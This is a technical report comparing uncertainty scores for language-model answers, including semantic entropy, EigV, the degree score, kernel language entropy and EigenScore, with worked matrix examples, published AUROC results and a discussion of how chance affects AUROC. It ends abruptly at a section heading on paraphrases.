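# Attention-based and eigenvalue-based uncertainty measures for language model answers

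## Uncertainty scores and what an AUROC of 0.5 means

When a large language model answers factual questions, its false answers read as fluently as its true ones. An uncertainty score is a number, computed for a question or an answer without looking up the facts, that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. Attention-based scores use the weights the model gives to earlier text as it writes. Eigenvalue-based scores use the eigenvalues of a matrix to summarise how much several answers to the same question differ. Both kinds of score rank wrong answers above right ones moderately well in some published tests, but do no better than a coin toss in others.

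In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, "What is the function of the stard10 protein?" The model answered that the protein negatively regulates the mTOR pathway, a signalling pathway in cells. The reference answer is that STARD10 transfers lipids. Further answers from the model described a role in the cell's actin skeleton, the regulation of meiotic recombination, and the regulation of lipid metabolism. When the researchers asked which European country has fado as its national music, the model answered Portugal, and the further answers they printed all agreed. Nothing in the wording of the mTOR answer marks it as doubtful, and the disagreement shows up only when the model answers the same question several times.

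A system with a usable uncertainty score can decline to answer the questions that score highest, or pass them on. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) describes handing such questions to a human operator, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) adds extra verification and document retrieval as options. These uses only work if wrong answers score higher than right ones more often than they would by chance.

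### Tokens, hidden states, attention and eigenvalues

The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the tokens so far. Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities, so a second run on the same question can produce a different answer. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are drawn. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers per question at temperature 1 and computed the uncertainty score from how much they disagreed. They graded a separate answer, drawn at temperature 0.1.

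A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents the token as a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, called the token's hidden state. We can think of a hidden state as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Several sampled answers then give several points, and we can measure how widely they scatter.

Within each layer, a number of units called attention heads mix information between tokens. For one head and one text, the attention matrix is the table of weights with which each token draws on itself and on earlier tokens. A made-up example, with whole words as tokens:

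| Token | Weight on "Fado" | Weight on "is" | Weight on "Portuguese" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fado" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "is" | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| "Portuguese" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Each row of the attention matrix sums to 1. The attention is causal, meaning a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so every entry above the diagonal is zero and the matrix is lower-triangular. The first token can attend only to itself, so the top-left entry is always 1.

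An eigenvalue of a square matrix M is a number λ for which some non-zero vector v satisfies Mv = λv, so M only scales v by λ. The determinant is the product of all the eigenvalues. A covariance matrix records how much a cloud of points varies along each axis and how far the axes vary together, and its eigenvalues are the variances along the cloud's own main directions. The covariance matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has eigenvalues 3 and 1, so its determinant is 3. The one with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) has eigenvalues 4 and 0, so its determinant is 0 and all the points lie on a single line. The total variance is 4 in both cases, but the determinant is zero whenever the cloud has no width in some direction, and its logarithm falls towards minus infinity as one direction collapses. EigenScore averages the log eigenvalues of a covariance matrix of hidden states, so it first adds a small constant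 to the matrix. EigV uses the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the similarities between sampled answers.

The eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, so the determinant of the attention matrix above is 1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. AttentionScore uses this shortcut, which avoids solving an equation for the eigenvalues. A small determinant here means only that some tokens put little weight on themselves. It does not measure spread, because an attention matrix does not describe a cloud of points.

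### Scores for questions and scores for answers

*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) writes some scores as U(x), where x is the question, and others as U(x, y), where y is a particular answer. A question-level score, U(x), is the same for every answer to the question. For example, a score based on disagreement among ten sampled answers about STARD10 is the same for the mTOR answer as for a correct one. An answer-level score, U(x, y), depends on the answer's text, so it can differ between the two.

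EigV and EigenScore are question-level scores, while AttentionScore is answer-level. A question-level score gives the same number to two rival answers to one question, so it can't be used to tell which is wrong. It can still help separate questions the model tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong. Agnimo and colleagues treat uncertainty as a property of the question by default, and regard answer-level scores as proxies for it computed from a single response.

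### Two comparators

A new score is worth its cost only if it beats what is already available. Sequence probability is about the cheapest thing to compare it with. It is the probability that the model assigns to its whole answer, and one obtains it by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the tokens before it:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

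Answers with higher probability should be correct more often, so the uncertainty score is 1 − P(y | x). Vashurin and colleagues list this as the simplest baseline of its kind. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a sequence probability P(y | x) of 0.684 and an uncertainty score of 0.316. The score needs no extra samples because the model already produces these probabilities when it generates the answer.

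The formula makes long answers look more uncertain than short ones, even when every token has the same probability. Three tokens at 0.9 each multiply to 0.73, and ten multiply to 0.35. Some researchers average the log-probabilities over the tokens to remove this effect. Farquhar and colleagues do this too, but concede that it has little theoretical justification. The score also depends on how the answer is phrased. Even if a model gives all its probability to answers that mean Paris, it may split that probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", so each phrasing looks less certain than the fact.

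Semantic entropy addresses the problem of phrasing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced it; the version in general use comes from Farquhar and colleagues a year later. One samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, adds up the probability in each group, and computes the entropy over the groups:

SE(x) = − Σ P(C | x) log P(C | x)

Here the sum runs over the groups of answers C, and their probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect with three answers to the question of France's capital. If the model gives Paris probability 0.5, Rome 0.4 and London 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If the three answers are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" with the same probabilities, ordinary entropy is still 0.94, but the first two belong together at 0.9 and the semantic entropy is 0.33. Where token probabilities are unavailable,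 Farquhar and colleagues use the share of sampled answers in each group instead. On that discrete version, three STARD10 answers with three different meanings give log 3, or about 1.10, and the unanimous fado answers give 0. (The 2023 paper estimated the entropy slightly differently, by a plain average of −log P over the groups, and the survey by Kang and colleagues still prints that formula.)

A second language model decides which answers to group together, counting two as equivalent if each entails the other in the context of the question. Kuhn and colleagues checked this model's decisions by hand on 300 generations and found them right in 92.7% of cases on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of conversational ones. The remaining errors can give a correct answer a high uncertainty score. This happened with a question about when BSkyB launched its digital service,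 where the model separated sampled answers of 1998 from those of 1 October 1998.

### AUROC as a count of pairs

The usual measure of how well an uncertainty score separates wrong answers from right ones is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of wrong answers flagged against the share of right answers flagged at every possible cut-off. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half.

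Suppose three wrong answers have uncertainty scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and three right answers have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer at 0.9 is above all three right ones, which gives 3 points. The one at 0.4 is above 0.3 and 0.2 but below 0.5, which gives 2 points. The one at 0.2 is below 0.5 and 0.3 and ties with the right answer at 0.2, which gives half a point. The total is 5.5 out of 9, an AUROC of 0.61. The 5.5 is the Mann–Whitney U statistic. Hanley and McNeil showed in 1982 that the AUROC is U divided by the number of pairs, and *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) restates this result.

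A perfect uncertainty score has an AUROC of 1. A score that is the same for every answer has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because every pair is tied. A random score has an expected AUROC of 0.5, whatever the proportion of wrong answers. For comparison, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of model and task, and 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning.

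Ties are common in practice. Discrete semantic entropy depends only on how many answers fall into each group, and ten answers allow only 42 combinations of group sizes, so the score takes at most 42 values. Every question whose ten answers all agree gets a score of zero, so the score cannot rank these questions against each other.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that right answers tend to get higher uncertainty scores than wrong ones. Reversing the sign of the score turns an AUROC of 0.30 into 0.70, so a value far below 0.5 is evidence that the score is related to correctness, but in the opposite direction from the one intended. Reversing the sign after seeing which answers were wrong uses the labels to build the score, so the reversed score needs to be tested on new questions.

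An AUROC of 0.5 also does not prove that a score carries no information, because AUROC detects only whether wrong answers tend to score higher or lower than right ones. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.1 and 0.9, and two right answers score 0.5 each. The wrong answer has the higher score in two of the four wrong-right pairs, so the AUROC is 0.5, even though the scores make the two groups easy to tell apart.

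AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all six scores in the first example by 100 leaves the AUROC at 0.61. A user therefore cannot learn from a high AUROC how likely a given answer is to be wrong, or where to set the cut-off for declining to answer. Calibration is a separate property. A score is calibrated if, among answers with a score of 0.3, about 30% are wrong. Many uncertainty scores are unbounded or negative, so they could not be calibrated as they stand. Vashurin and colleagues find raw scores good for ranking but confusing for users, and convert them by fitting a mapping on held-out questions with known answer quality. One of their methods sorts those questions into bins by score and reports the average quality in each bin.

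### How far chance alone moves the result

A worthless score will rarely produce exactly 0.5 on a finite test. If wrong and right answers draw their scores from the same distribution, the standard error of the AUROC is

√[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 · n₁ · n₀)]

where n₁ is the number of wrong answers and n₀ the number of right ones. (The variance under this assumption appears in *Stable Feature Selection with Applications to MALDI Imaging Mass Spectrometry Data* (2020), whose subject is remote from language models but whose statistic is the same.) About 95% of worthless scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of 0.5.

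| Wrong answers | Right answers | Standard error | Range compatible with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.132 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 20 | 180 | 0.068 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.041 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.029 | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.018 | 0.46 to 0.54 |

The range of AUROCs expected by chance depends mostly on the size of the smaller group, whether that is the right or the wrong answers. The range is much wider for 200 questions with only 20 errors than for 200 with an even split, so a test on a very accurate model needs many more questions. Farquhar and colleagues used 400 test questions per dataset and Kang and colleagues used 1,000, which correspond to the last two rows if half the answers are wrong. The AUROC of 0.61 from three wrong and three right answers has a standard error of 0.25 under chance, so it is not evidence that the score separates right answers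 from wrong ones.

The formula ignores ties, which make the true standard error somewhat smaller, and it assumes independent observations, an assumption that fails when a test includes several answers to the same question. It also describes only the variation around 0.5 for a worthless score. A confidence interval around an observed AUROC of 0.70, for example, needs another calculation because the variance then depends on the data, as shown in *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics* (2017). The same is true when the AUROC is 0.5 but the two groups have differently shaped distributions, as in the example with 0.1 and 0.9. *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (2025) derives a variance for that case. Agnimo and colleagues avoid the formulas by resampling their test questions 1,000 times and observing how much the AUROC varies.

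In this report, an AUROC is near chance if its 95% interval includes 0.5. For the many studies that report no interval, near chance means an AUROC from 0.45 to 0.55. This range is a rough convention. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, an uninformative score's AUROC would fall outside it about one time in five by chance, while with several thousand answers, an AUROC of 0.54 would be a small but real effect.

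## Eigenvalues of a similarity matrix over sampled answers

Semantic entropy sorts sampled answers into groups, which treats any two answers as either the same in meaning or different, but many pairs fall in between. Asked which city had Zeus as its patron god, a model might answer "Olympia" in one sample and "Greece" in another, which are related but not equivalent. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) proposed several scores that count such pairs as partly similar. The scores need only the text of the answers, which is useful because companies often sell access to a model without revealing its token probabilities. EigV, the best known, treats the sampled answers as points in a network and estimates, on a continuous scale, how many meanings they contain.

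### From sampled answers to a score

The procedure starts with m sampled answers to one question. A similarity function then gives each ordered pair of answers a number between 0 and 1. Lin and colleagues tried three such functions.

The simplest similarity function is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. It ignores word order and gives "not" the same weight as any other word. The other two functions use a natural language inference model, a classifier that takes two texts and estimates the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Entailment similarity is the probability of entailment. Non-contradiction similarity is one minus the probability of contradiction, so unrelated answers count as similar. Lin and colleagues used DeBERTa-large as the classifier and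 put the question before each answer to give context to short answers such as "Olympia". Classifying all 380 ordered pairs of twenty distinct answers took about 0.8 seconds per question, compared with 2 to 11 seconds to generate the answers.

Entailment can hold in one direction only, so the two numbers for a pair may differ. Their average is w_ij, and the table of all these averages is the similarity matrix W. Adding up row i gives the degree d_i, the total similarity of answer i to all m answers, itself included. With the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D, the normalised graph Laplacian is

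L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

where I is the identity matrix. The product on the right is W with each entry w_ij divided by √(d_i d_j). If λ₁, …, λₘ are the eigenvalues of L, then

EigV = Σ max(0, 1 − λₖ)

### What the sum measures

The matrix L equals I − N, where N = D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), so each eigenvalue λ of L corresponds to an eigenvalue 1 − λ of N. EigV is therefore the sum of the positive eigenvalues of N.

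Suppose first that the answers fall into groups by meaning, with similarity 1 within each group and 0 between groups. In a group of g answers, every answer has degree g, so the group's block of N is a g × g matrix filled with 1/g. This block has one eigenvalue of 1, and the rest are 0. Each group therefore adds 1 to the sum, and EigV equals the number of groups.

Lin and colleagues justify the score by a theorem from spectral clustering, which states that L has as many zero eigenvalues as the network has connected components. Eigenvalues between 0 and 1 also add to EigV, so it equals the number of components only if the 0s and 1s in the similarity matrix are consistent, meaning that two answers that both match a third also match each other.

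For graded similarities there is a shortcut. The eigenvalues of any square matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, and the diagonal entries of N are w_ii/d_i. If each answer has similarity 1 to itself, these are 1/d_i. If W also has no negative eigenvalues, then neither does N, the max in the formula never takes effect, and

EigV = Σ 1/d_i

In this case, one can compute EigV from the row sums of W without calculating any eigenvalues. Two similarity matrices with the same row sums therefore have the same EigV, even if their individual entries differ.

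Jaccard similarity always satisfies the condition. If the vocabulary is put in a random order, the Jaccard similarity of two answers is the probability that both have the same earliest word in that order. Any one ordering groups the answers by their earliest word, and the matrix with 1 for pairs in the same group and 0 for all other pairs has no negative eigenvalues. The Jaccard matrix is the average of these matrices over all orderings, so it has no negative eigenvalues either.

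An inference model gives no such guarantee, because it can judge pairs inconsistently. Suppose it matches "Olympia" with "Olympia, Greece", and "Olympia, Greece" with "Greece", but not "Olympia" with "Greece". The degrees are 2, 3 and 2, and Σ 1/d_i is 1.33. The eigenvalues of N are 1, 0.5 and −0.17. EigV omits the negative eigenvalue and equals 1.5, although the three answers form a single connected component. In general, EigV exceeds Σ 1/d_i by the total absolute value of the negative eigenvalues, so using eigenvalues instead of degrees adds a small penalty for inconsistent similarity judgements.

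### A worked example

Take five sampled answers to one question, three of them "Paris" and two "Lyon". Let the similarity be 0.9 between two phrasings of the same city, 0.2 between different cities, and 1 between an answer and itself. Each Paris answer has degree 1 + 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2 = 3.2, and each Lyon answer has degree 1 + 0.9 + 3 × 0.2 = 2.5. This W has no negative eigenvalues, so EigV is 3/3.2 + 2/2.5, or about 1.74, where a count of groups would give 2. The full list of eigenvalues shows where the 1.74 comes from:

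| Eigenvalue λ of L | Contribution 1 − λ | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | All five answers taken together |
| 0.365 | 0.635 | The split between Paris and Lyon |
| 0.960 | 0.040 | The difference between the two Lyon answers |
| 0.969 (twice) | 0.031 (twice) | The differences among the three Paris answers |

The similarity of 0.2 between the cities lowers the second contribution from 1 to 0.635. The imperfect match between phrasings of the same city adds back about 0.10.

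Lin and colleagues give two real examples with ten answers each. For a question about Dave Gilmore and Roger Waters' rock group, the answers had two or three meanings and EigV was slightly above 2. For a question about what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier, the answers were more varied and EigV was almost 6.

If all m answers have the same similarity s to one another, every degree is 1 + (m − 1)s and

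EigV = m / (1 + (m − 1)s)

With twenty answers, EigV is 20 at s = 0, 6.9 at s = 0.1, 1.9 at s = 0.5 and 1 at s = 1. Most of the drop occurs between complete disagreement (s = 0) and very slight agreement (s = 0.1). EigV also depends on the number of samples. At s = 0.1, it is 3.6 with five answers and 6.9 with twenty, so scores are only comparable between questions with the same number of samples.

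### Related scores

EigV was meant to refine another score, the number of meaning groups. Kuhn and colleagues used this number alongside semantic entropy. In Lin and colleagues' version, two answers belong to the same group if the inference model assigns entailment a higher probability than contradiction in both directions.

The degree score comes from the same matrix W. For a question it is

1 − (d₁ + … + dₘ)/m²

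which is one minus the average similarity over all pairs. An answer also gets a confidence of its own, d_i/m, its average similarity to the whole sample. When the shortcut holds, EigV is the average of the reciprocals of these confidences, and the degree score is one minus their plain average. If all degrees are equal, the two scores rank questions identically. They differ when some answers are much more isolated than others, because a reciprocal grows quickly as a degree shrinks. In the Paris and Lyon example the degree score is 0.416.

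Eccentricity uses the k eigenvectors of L whose eigenvalues lie below a cut-off. The i-th entries of these vectors become the coordinates of answer i, so that similar answers lie close together. The eccentricity of an answer is its distance from the average position, and the eccentricity of the question is the square root of the sum of these squared distances over all answers. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) likewise lists eccentricity and the degree score in question-level and answer-level forms.

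The question-level form gives little more than a count of the small eigenvalues, k. Each of the k eigenvectors has length 1, so their squared entries add up to k. Because the eigenvectors are perpendicular to one another, subtracting the average position removes at most 1 from that total, and the squared eccentricity of a question always lies between k − 1 and k. The answer-level form is more useful because it can pick out unusual answers. With clean groups, an answer in a group of size g lies at squared distance 1/g − 1/m from the centre, so answers in small groups lie furthest out.

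Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, replaced the count with an entropy. Their inference model picks one verdict for each ordered pair: entailment is worth 1, neutral 0.5 and contradiction 0. The weight between two answers is the sum over both directions, so it runs from 0 to 2. From the weights they form the plain Laplacian D − W and then the heat kernel

K = e^(−t(D − W))

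K is named after heat flow in physics. Its entry (i, j) is the amount of heat that reaches answer j after time t if one unit starts at answer i and flows along the weights. The default t is 0.3. The method rescales K so that its diagonal adds up to 1. The eigenvalues are then non-negative and also add up to 1, like a probability distribution. The score is the von Neumann entropy, −Σ μ log μ over the eigenvalues μ of the rescaled K.

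When no links connect the m answers, no heat flows, so every eigenvalue is 1/m and the entropy is at its maximum, log m. When strong links connect every pair, one eigenvalue is close to 1 and the entropy is close to 0. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) derives the same two extremes for a network of alternative tokens instead of whole answers.

Nikitin and colleagues prove that their score can reproduce semantic entropy for any grouping. The required kernel has one block per group, with all entries in a block equal and the block's diagonal adding up to the group's probability. The heat kernel usually differs from this one. For three "Paris" and two "Lyon" answers, with full entailment inside the groups and contradiction between them, the heat kernel at t = 0.3 gives an entropy of 1.33, while discrete semantic entropy is 0.67. If the groups are neutral to each other instead of contradictory,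 the kernel entropy falls to 1.09 and the semantic entropy stays at 0.67. Nikitin and colleagues wanted this behaviour because a model that gives related answers seems less uncertain than one whose answers conflict.

The scores also differ in how they treat a single outlier. The table compares two samples of ten answers, one split nine to one and the other five to five, with full agreement inside the groups and none between them:

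| Score | Nine and one | Five and five |
|---|---|---|
| Number of meaning groups | 2 | 2 |
| EigV | 2 | 2 |
| Eccentricity of the question | 1 | 1 |
| Degree score | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Kernel language entropy (t = 0.3) | 0.53 | 1.37 |

When the similarity between two groups of answers is 0, one stray answer among ten raises EigV as much as an even split does. With graded similarities, EigV can differ between the two samples. If the similarity between the groups is 0.2, EigV is 1.34 for the nine-to-one sample and 1.67 for the even one.

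In *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation*, Da, Chen and colleagues (2024) object to averaging the two directions of entailment. They keep the one-way probabilities, add the Jaccard similarity to each, and divide every row by its sum. Their Laplacian is I − D^(−1)A, where A is the asymmetric matrix and D holds its row sums. They then compute the score with the EigV formula. If A were symmetric, this Laplacian would have the same eigenvalues as L, so any change in the score comes from the asymmetry.

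As a made-up example that leaves out the Jaccard term, suppose "Olympia, Greece" entails "Greece" with probability 0.95, and the reverse holds with probability 0.10. Averaging the two probabilities gives a similarity of 0.525 and an EigV of 1.31, while the directed version gives 1/1.95 + 1/1.10, or 1.42. With three or more answers, an asymmetric matrix can have complex eigenvalues, in which case the formula needs another rule, such as keeping only their real parts.

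### The results of 2023

Lin and colleagues tested their scores on three question sets. TriviaQA (9,960 questions) and Natural Questions (3,610, taken from Google searches) were closed-book, so the models had to rely on what they learned in training. CoQA (7,983) supplied a passage to read. OPT (13 billion parameters), LLaMA (13 billion), LLaMA 2 and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo each gave 20 answers per question. gpt-3.5-turbo also graded the answers against the references. In a small sample, its grades matched the researchers' own for 91% of answers from CoQA, 96% from Natural Questions and 98% from TriviaQA.

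The table gives the AUROC of four question-level scores, with EigV and the degree score computed from entailment similarity. Semantic entropy is missing for gpt-3.5-turbo because its token probabilities were not available.

| Questions | Model | EigV | Degree score | Number of groups | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | LLaMA | 0.865 | 0.871 | 0.788 | 0.766 |
| TriviaQA | LLaMA 2 | 0.892 | 0.891 | 0.860 | 0.898 |
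| TriviaQA | OPT | 0.861 | 0.872 | 0.750 | 0.862 |
| TriviaQA | gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.818 | 0.807 | 0.747 | – |
| Natural Questions | LLaMA | 0.751 | 0.759 | 0.606 | 0.698 |
| Natural Questions | LLaMA 2 | 0.765 | 0.763 | 0.710 | 0.735 |
| Natural Questions | OPT | 0.770 | 0.779 | 0.605 | 0.792 |
| Natural Questions | gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.691 | 0.674 | 0.629 | – |
| CoQA | LLaMA | 0.777 | 0.782 | 0.593 | 0.733 |
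| CoQA | LLaMA 2 | 0.779 | 0.778 | 0.636 | 0.730 |
| CoQA | OPT | 0.756 | 0.765 | 0.597 | 0.717 |
| CoQA | gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.722 | 0.715 | 0.524 | – |

The 2023 paper thus reports AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.89 for EigV, well above chance in every row. The most imbalanced test was OPT on Natural Questions, where only about 220 of 2,610 answers were right. On a test with that balance, an uninformative score would have an AUROC between roughly 0.46 and 0.54.

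EigV beats the number of groups in all twelve rows, and it beats semantic entropy in six of the nine rows that include both. Its lead over the number of groups is widest on CoQA, where the number of groups scores 0.524 for gpt-3.5-turbo. That is near chance, perhaps because so many questions have the same small number of groups and therefore tie.

EigV and the degree score always differ by less than 0.02. Lin and colleagues observed that the choice of similarity function matters more than the choice between EigV, degree and eccentricity. The algebra above explains much of this, since EigV and the degree score are both exactly or nearly averages over the same degrees. These results are good evidence for comparing sampled answers by entailment but little evidence for using eigenvalues, because a score that averages the similarities does equally well.

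On TriviaQA, the answer-level degree score had an AUROC of 0.946 for LLaMA and 0.928 for OPT, compared with 0.871 and 0.872 for the question-level form. The two forms were almost level for LLaMA 2 and gpt-3.5-turbo. The answers being judged were the 20 samples themselves. LLaMA and OPT were often wrong and generated their samples at temperature 1, so right answers were mixed with many stray wrong ones, and an answer-level score can pick out the wrong ones. A system that shows its user one answer drawn at low temperature would probably gain less.

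EigV performs worse with fewer samples, though still better than chance. With three answers instead of twenty, its AUROC on TriviaQA fell from 0.892 to 0.825 for LLaMA 2 and from 0.818 to 0.730 for gpt-3.5-turbo. At temperature 0 all samples are identical, so every question gets an EigV of 1.

For their published figures, Lin and colleagues also tuned the inference model's temperature, using 1,000 questions set aside in each run to choose a value between 0.1 and 7. This temperature is separate from the sampling temperature. A low value pushes the similarities towards 0 and 1, and a high one pulls all three of the classifier's probabilities towards a third. They warn that their scores may miss factual errors the language model learned from its training text, since it can repeat such an error in every sample.

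Nikitin and colleagues tested kernel language entropy a year later on 12 models and five datasets. They sampled ten answers per question and judged a separate low-temperature answer. For Llama 2 70B Chat, kernel language entropy had an AUROC of 0.84 on TriviaQA and 0.78 on Natural Questions, against 0.77 and 0.71 for semantic entropy. For Falcon 40B Instruct, the figures were 0.80 against 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.76 against 0.78 on Natural Questions, each with a margin of error of 0.02 to 0.03. The advantage was clear for instruction-tuned models and marginal for the others. The baselines did not include EigV or the degree score, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the heat kernel and how much from graded similarity.

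### Errors of the similarity function

All these scores depend on W, and the matrix algebra cannot correct a wrong entry. The entries are also easy to misread, since an entailment probability of 0.5 means that the classifier is undecided, not that the two answers are half alike.

Word overlap often fails to detect paraphrases. One CoQA question asked how a man was travelling, and the reference answer was that he was walking. A model gave ten answers that all meant this, including "by foot", "on foot", "walked" and "with his own feet". EigV computed from their Jaccard similarities, ignoring capital letters, is 4.9, but it would be 1 with an inference model that recognised every paraphrase. Paraphrases hurt the overall results less than this example suggests, because many factual answers are names with few alternative wordings. On Natural Questions, EigV from word overlap scored 0.754 for LLaMA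 and 0.776 for OPT, marginally better than EigV from entailment.

Inference models can also miss a shared meaning. Da and colleagues give the example of the question "How many students became heroes?" One answer listed three names, and another said that three students became heroes. The answers are compatible, but their similarity was near 0 whether measured by entailment or by word overlap. Da and colleagues therefore have another language model use the passage to expand each answer into its full claims before the answers are compared.

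The three similarity functions score a pair of answers differently when one is vaguer than the other. "Olympia" and "Greece" share no words, so their Jaccard similarity is 0 and a sample containing one of each has an EigV of 2. Entailment probably holds in only one direction, so averaging the two directions gives an intermediate similarity. Non-contradiction similarity should be close to 1, because Olympia is in Greece and the two answers are compatible, and EigV is then also close to 1. Whether the score should rise depends on the question. The Zeus question asks for a city, so "Greece" does not answer it and a higher score is appropriate. The BSkyB answers differed only in how precise the date was, so a higher score there is a false alarm.

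Non-contradiction similarity performs poorly on open questions. When a model was asked why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, its answers included "There's no cure", "a large flock of birds", "Soldiers returning from battle" and "because they were". Hardly any of these contradict one another, so EigV was low even though most of the answers were poor. With entailment similarity, EigV was high. On Natural Questions, switching from entailment to non-contradiction lowered the AUROC of EigV from 0.770 to 0.680 for OPT and from 0.751 to 0.694 for LLaMA, but raised it slightly for gpt-3.5-turbo, from 0.691 to 0.700. Agnimo and colleagues still recommend considering contradiction-based scores, particularly eccentricity, for short factual answers when only the text is available.

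Word overlap also makes the score for conflicting dates depend on how the answers are phrased. If five answers are "1998" and five are "1999", the Jaccard similarity between the groups is 0 and EigV is 2. If the same model writes "The service launched in 1998" and "The service launched in 1999", four of the six distinct words are shared, so the similarity rises to 0.67 and EigV falls to 1.2, even though the disagreement is the same. An inference model should mark both pairs as contradictions, but that label doesn't reflect how far apart the dates are, so answering 1999 instead of 1998 raises the score as much as answering 1898.

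Some questions have more than one right answer. Lin and colleagues mention the question of when the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl, as of 2023. The game took place in February 2018 but belongs to the 2017 season, so either year is defensible. A model that gives each year half the time gets an EigV of about 2, the same as a model that splits its answers evenly between a right year and a wrong one. The similarity function correctly treats the two years as different answers, but EigV measures how widely answers spread, which can be high even when all of them are right.

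## Eigenvalues of the hidden states of sampled answers

EigV needs a second model to judge which answers agree, and that model's mistakes affect the score. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed comparing sampled answers by their hidden states, the internal representations the language model computes while generating them. The resulting score, EigenScore, needs no second model, but it can't be computed for a language model that returns only text. Chen and colleagues expected hidden states to preserve information about meaning that is lost when the model picks words, and so to solve the problem of paraphrases, but the formula gives reason to doubt this.

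### From hidden states to a score

The model first gives K sampled answers to one question. For each answer i, EigenScore takes the hidden state of the last token at the middle layer of the model, a list of d numbers called zᵢ. The last token can draw on every earlier one through attention, so its hidden state can summarise the whole answer. The next step subtracts from each zᵢ the average of its own d numbers. The dot products of the resulting vectors fill a K × K matrix Σ, which Chen and colleagues call the covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds the squared length of each vector, and an off-diagonal entry is large when two answers have hidden states that point the same way. The score is

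EigenScore = (1/K) log det(Σ + αI) = (1/K) Σₖ log λₖ

where the λₖ are the eigenvalues of Σ + αI and the regulariser α is 0.001.

If all K answers have the same hidden state, Σ has one positive eigenvalue and K − 1 zeros. The regulariser turns each zero into 0.001, which keeps the logarithm finite and sets a lower bound on the score. As the hidden states spread in different directions, more eigenvalues rise above 0.001.

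Chen and colleagues drew ten answers per question at temperature 0.5. They found that layers near the middle of the model worked much better than the first or last ones, and that the last token worked better than an average over all tokens. Performance improved with more samples up to about 15 and dropped at temperatures above 1. They compared layers on CoQA, which is also one of their test sets, so the CoQA results may slightly overstate how well the chosen layer works.

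They interpret the score as differential entropy, the counterpart of entropy for continuous quantities. The differential entropy of a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix C is ½ log det C plus a constant, so the interpretation assumes that the hidden states of sampled answers are Gaussian. This is doubtful when the answers form a few separate clusters, such as "Paris" and "Lyon".

C and Σ also differ. C is a d × d matrix that measures spread around the average answer. Ten answers can vary around their average in at most nine directions out of thousands, so the C estimated from them has determinant 0 and the entropy is minus infinity. Adding α to C gives a finite value, as if every dimension contained a little independent noise. Σ does not measure spread around the average answer, because the centring removes only each vector's own mean, so it is safer to read EigenScore as a measure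 of how much the hidden states differ in direction.

### Two answers

With two answers the score is easy to compute by hand. Suppose both centred hidden states have length 1, and let ρ be the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The eigenvalues are then 1 + ρ + α and 1 − ρ + α, and EigenScore is half the sum of their logarithms. With α = 0.001 and natural logarithms:

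| Cosine similarity ρ | Larger eigenvalue | Smaller eigenvalue | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.001 | 0.001 | −3.11 |
| 0.99 | 1.991 | 0.011 | −1.91 |
| 0.9 | 1.901 | 0.101 | −0.83 |
| 0.5 | 1.501 | 0.501 | −0.14 |
| 0 | 1.001 | 1.001 | 0.00 |

The score rises by 2.28 when the answers go from identical (ρ = 1) to nearly identical (ρ = 0.9), but by only 0.83 from there to unrelated answers. More than a third of the total increase occurs between ρ = 1 and ρ = 0.99. The larger eigenvalue has little effect because it only halves across the table, while the smaller one grows a thousandfold.

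### What this means for paraphrases

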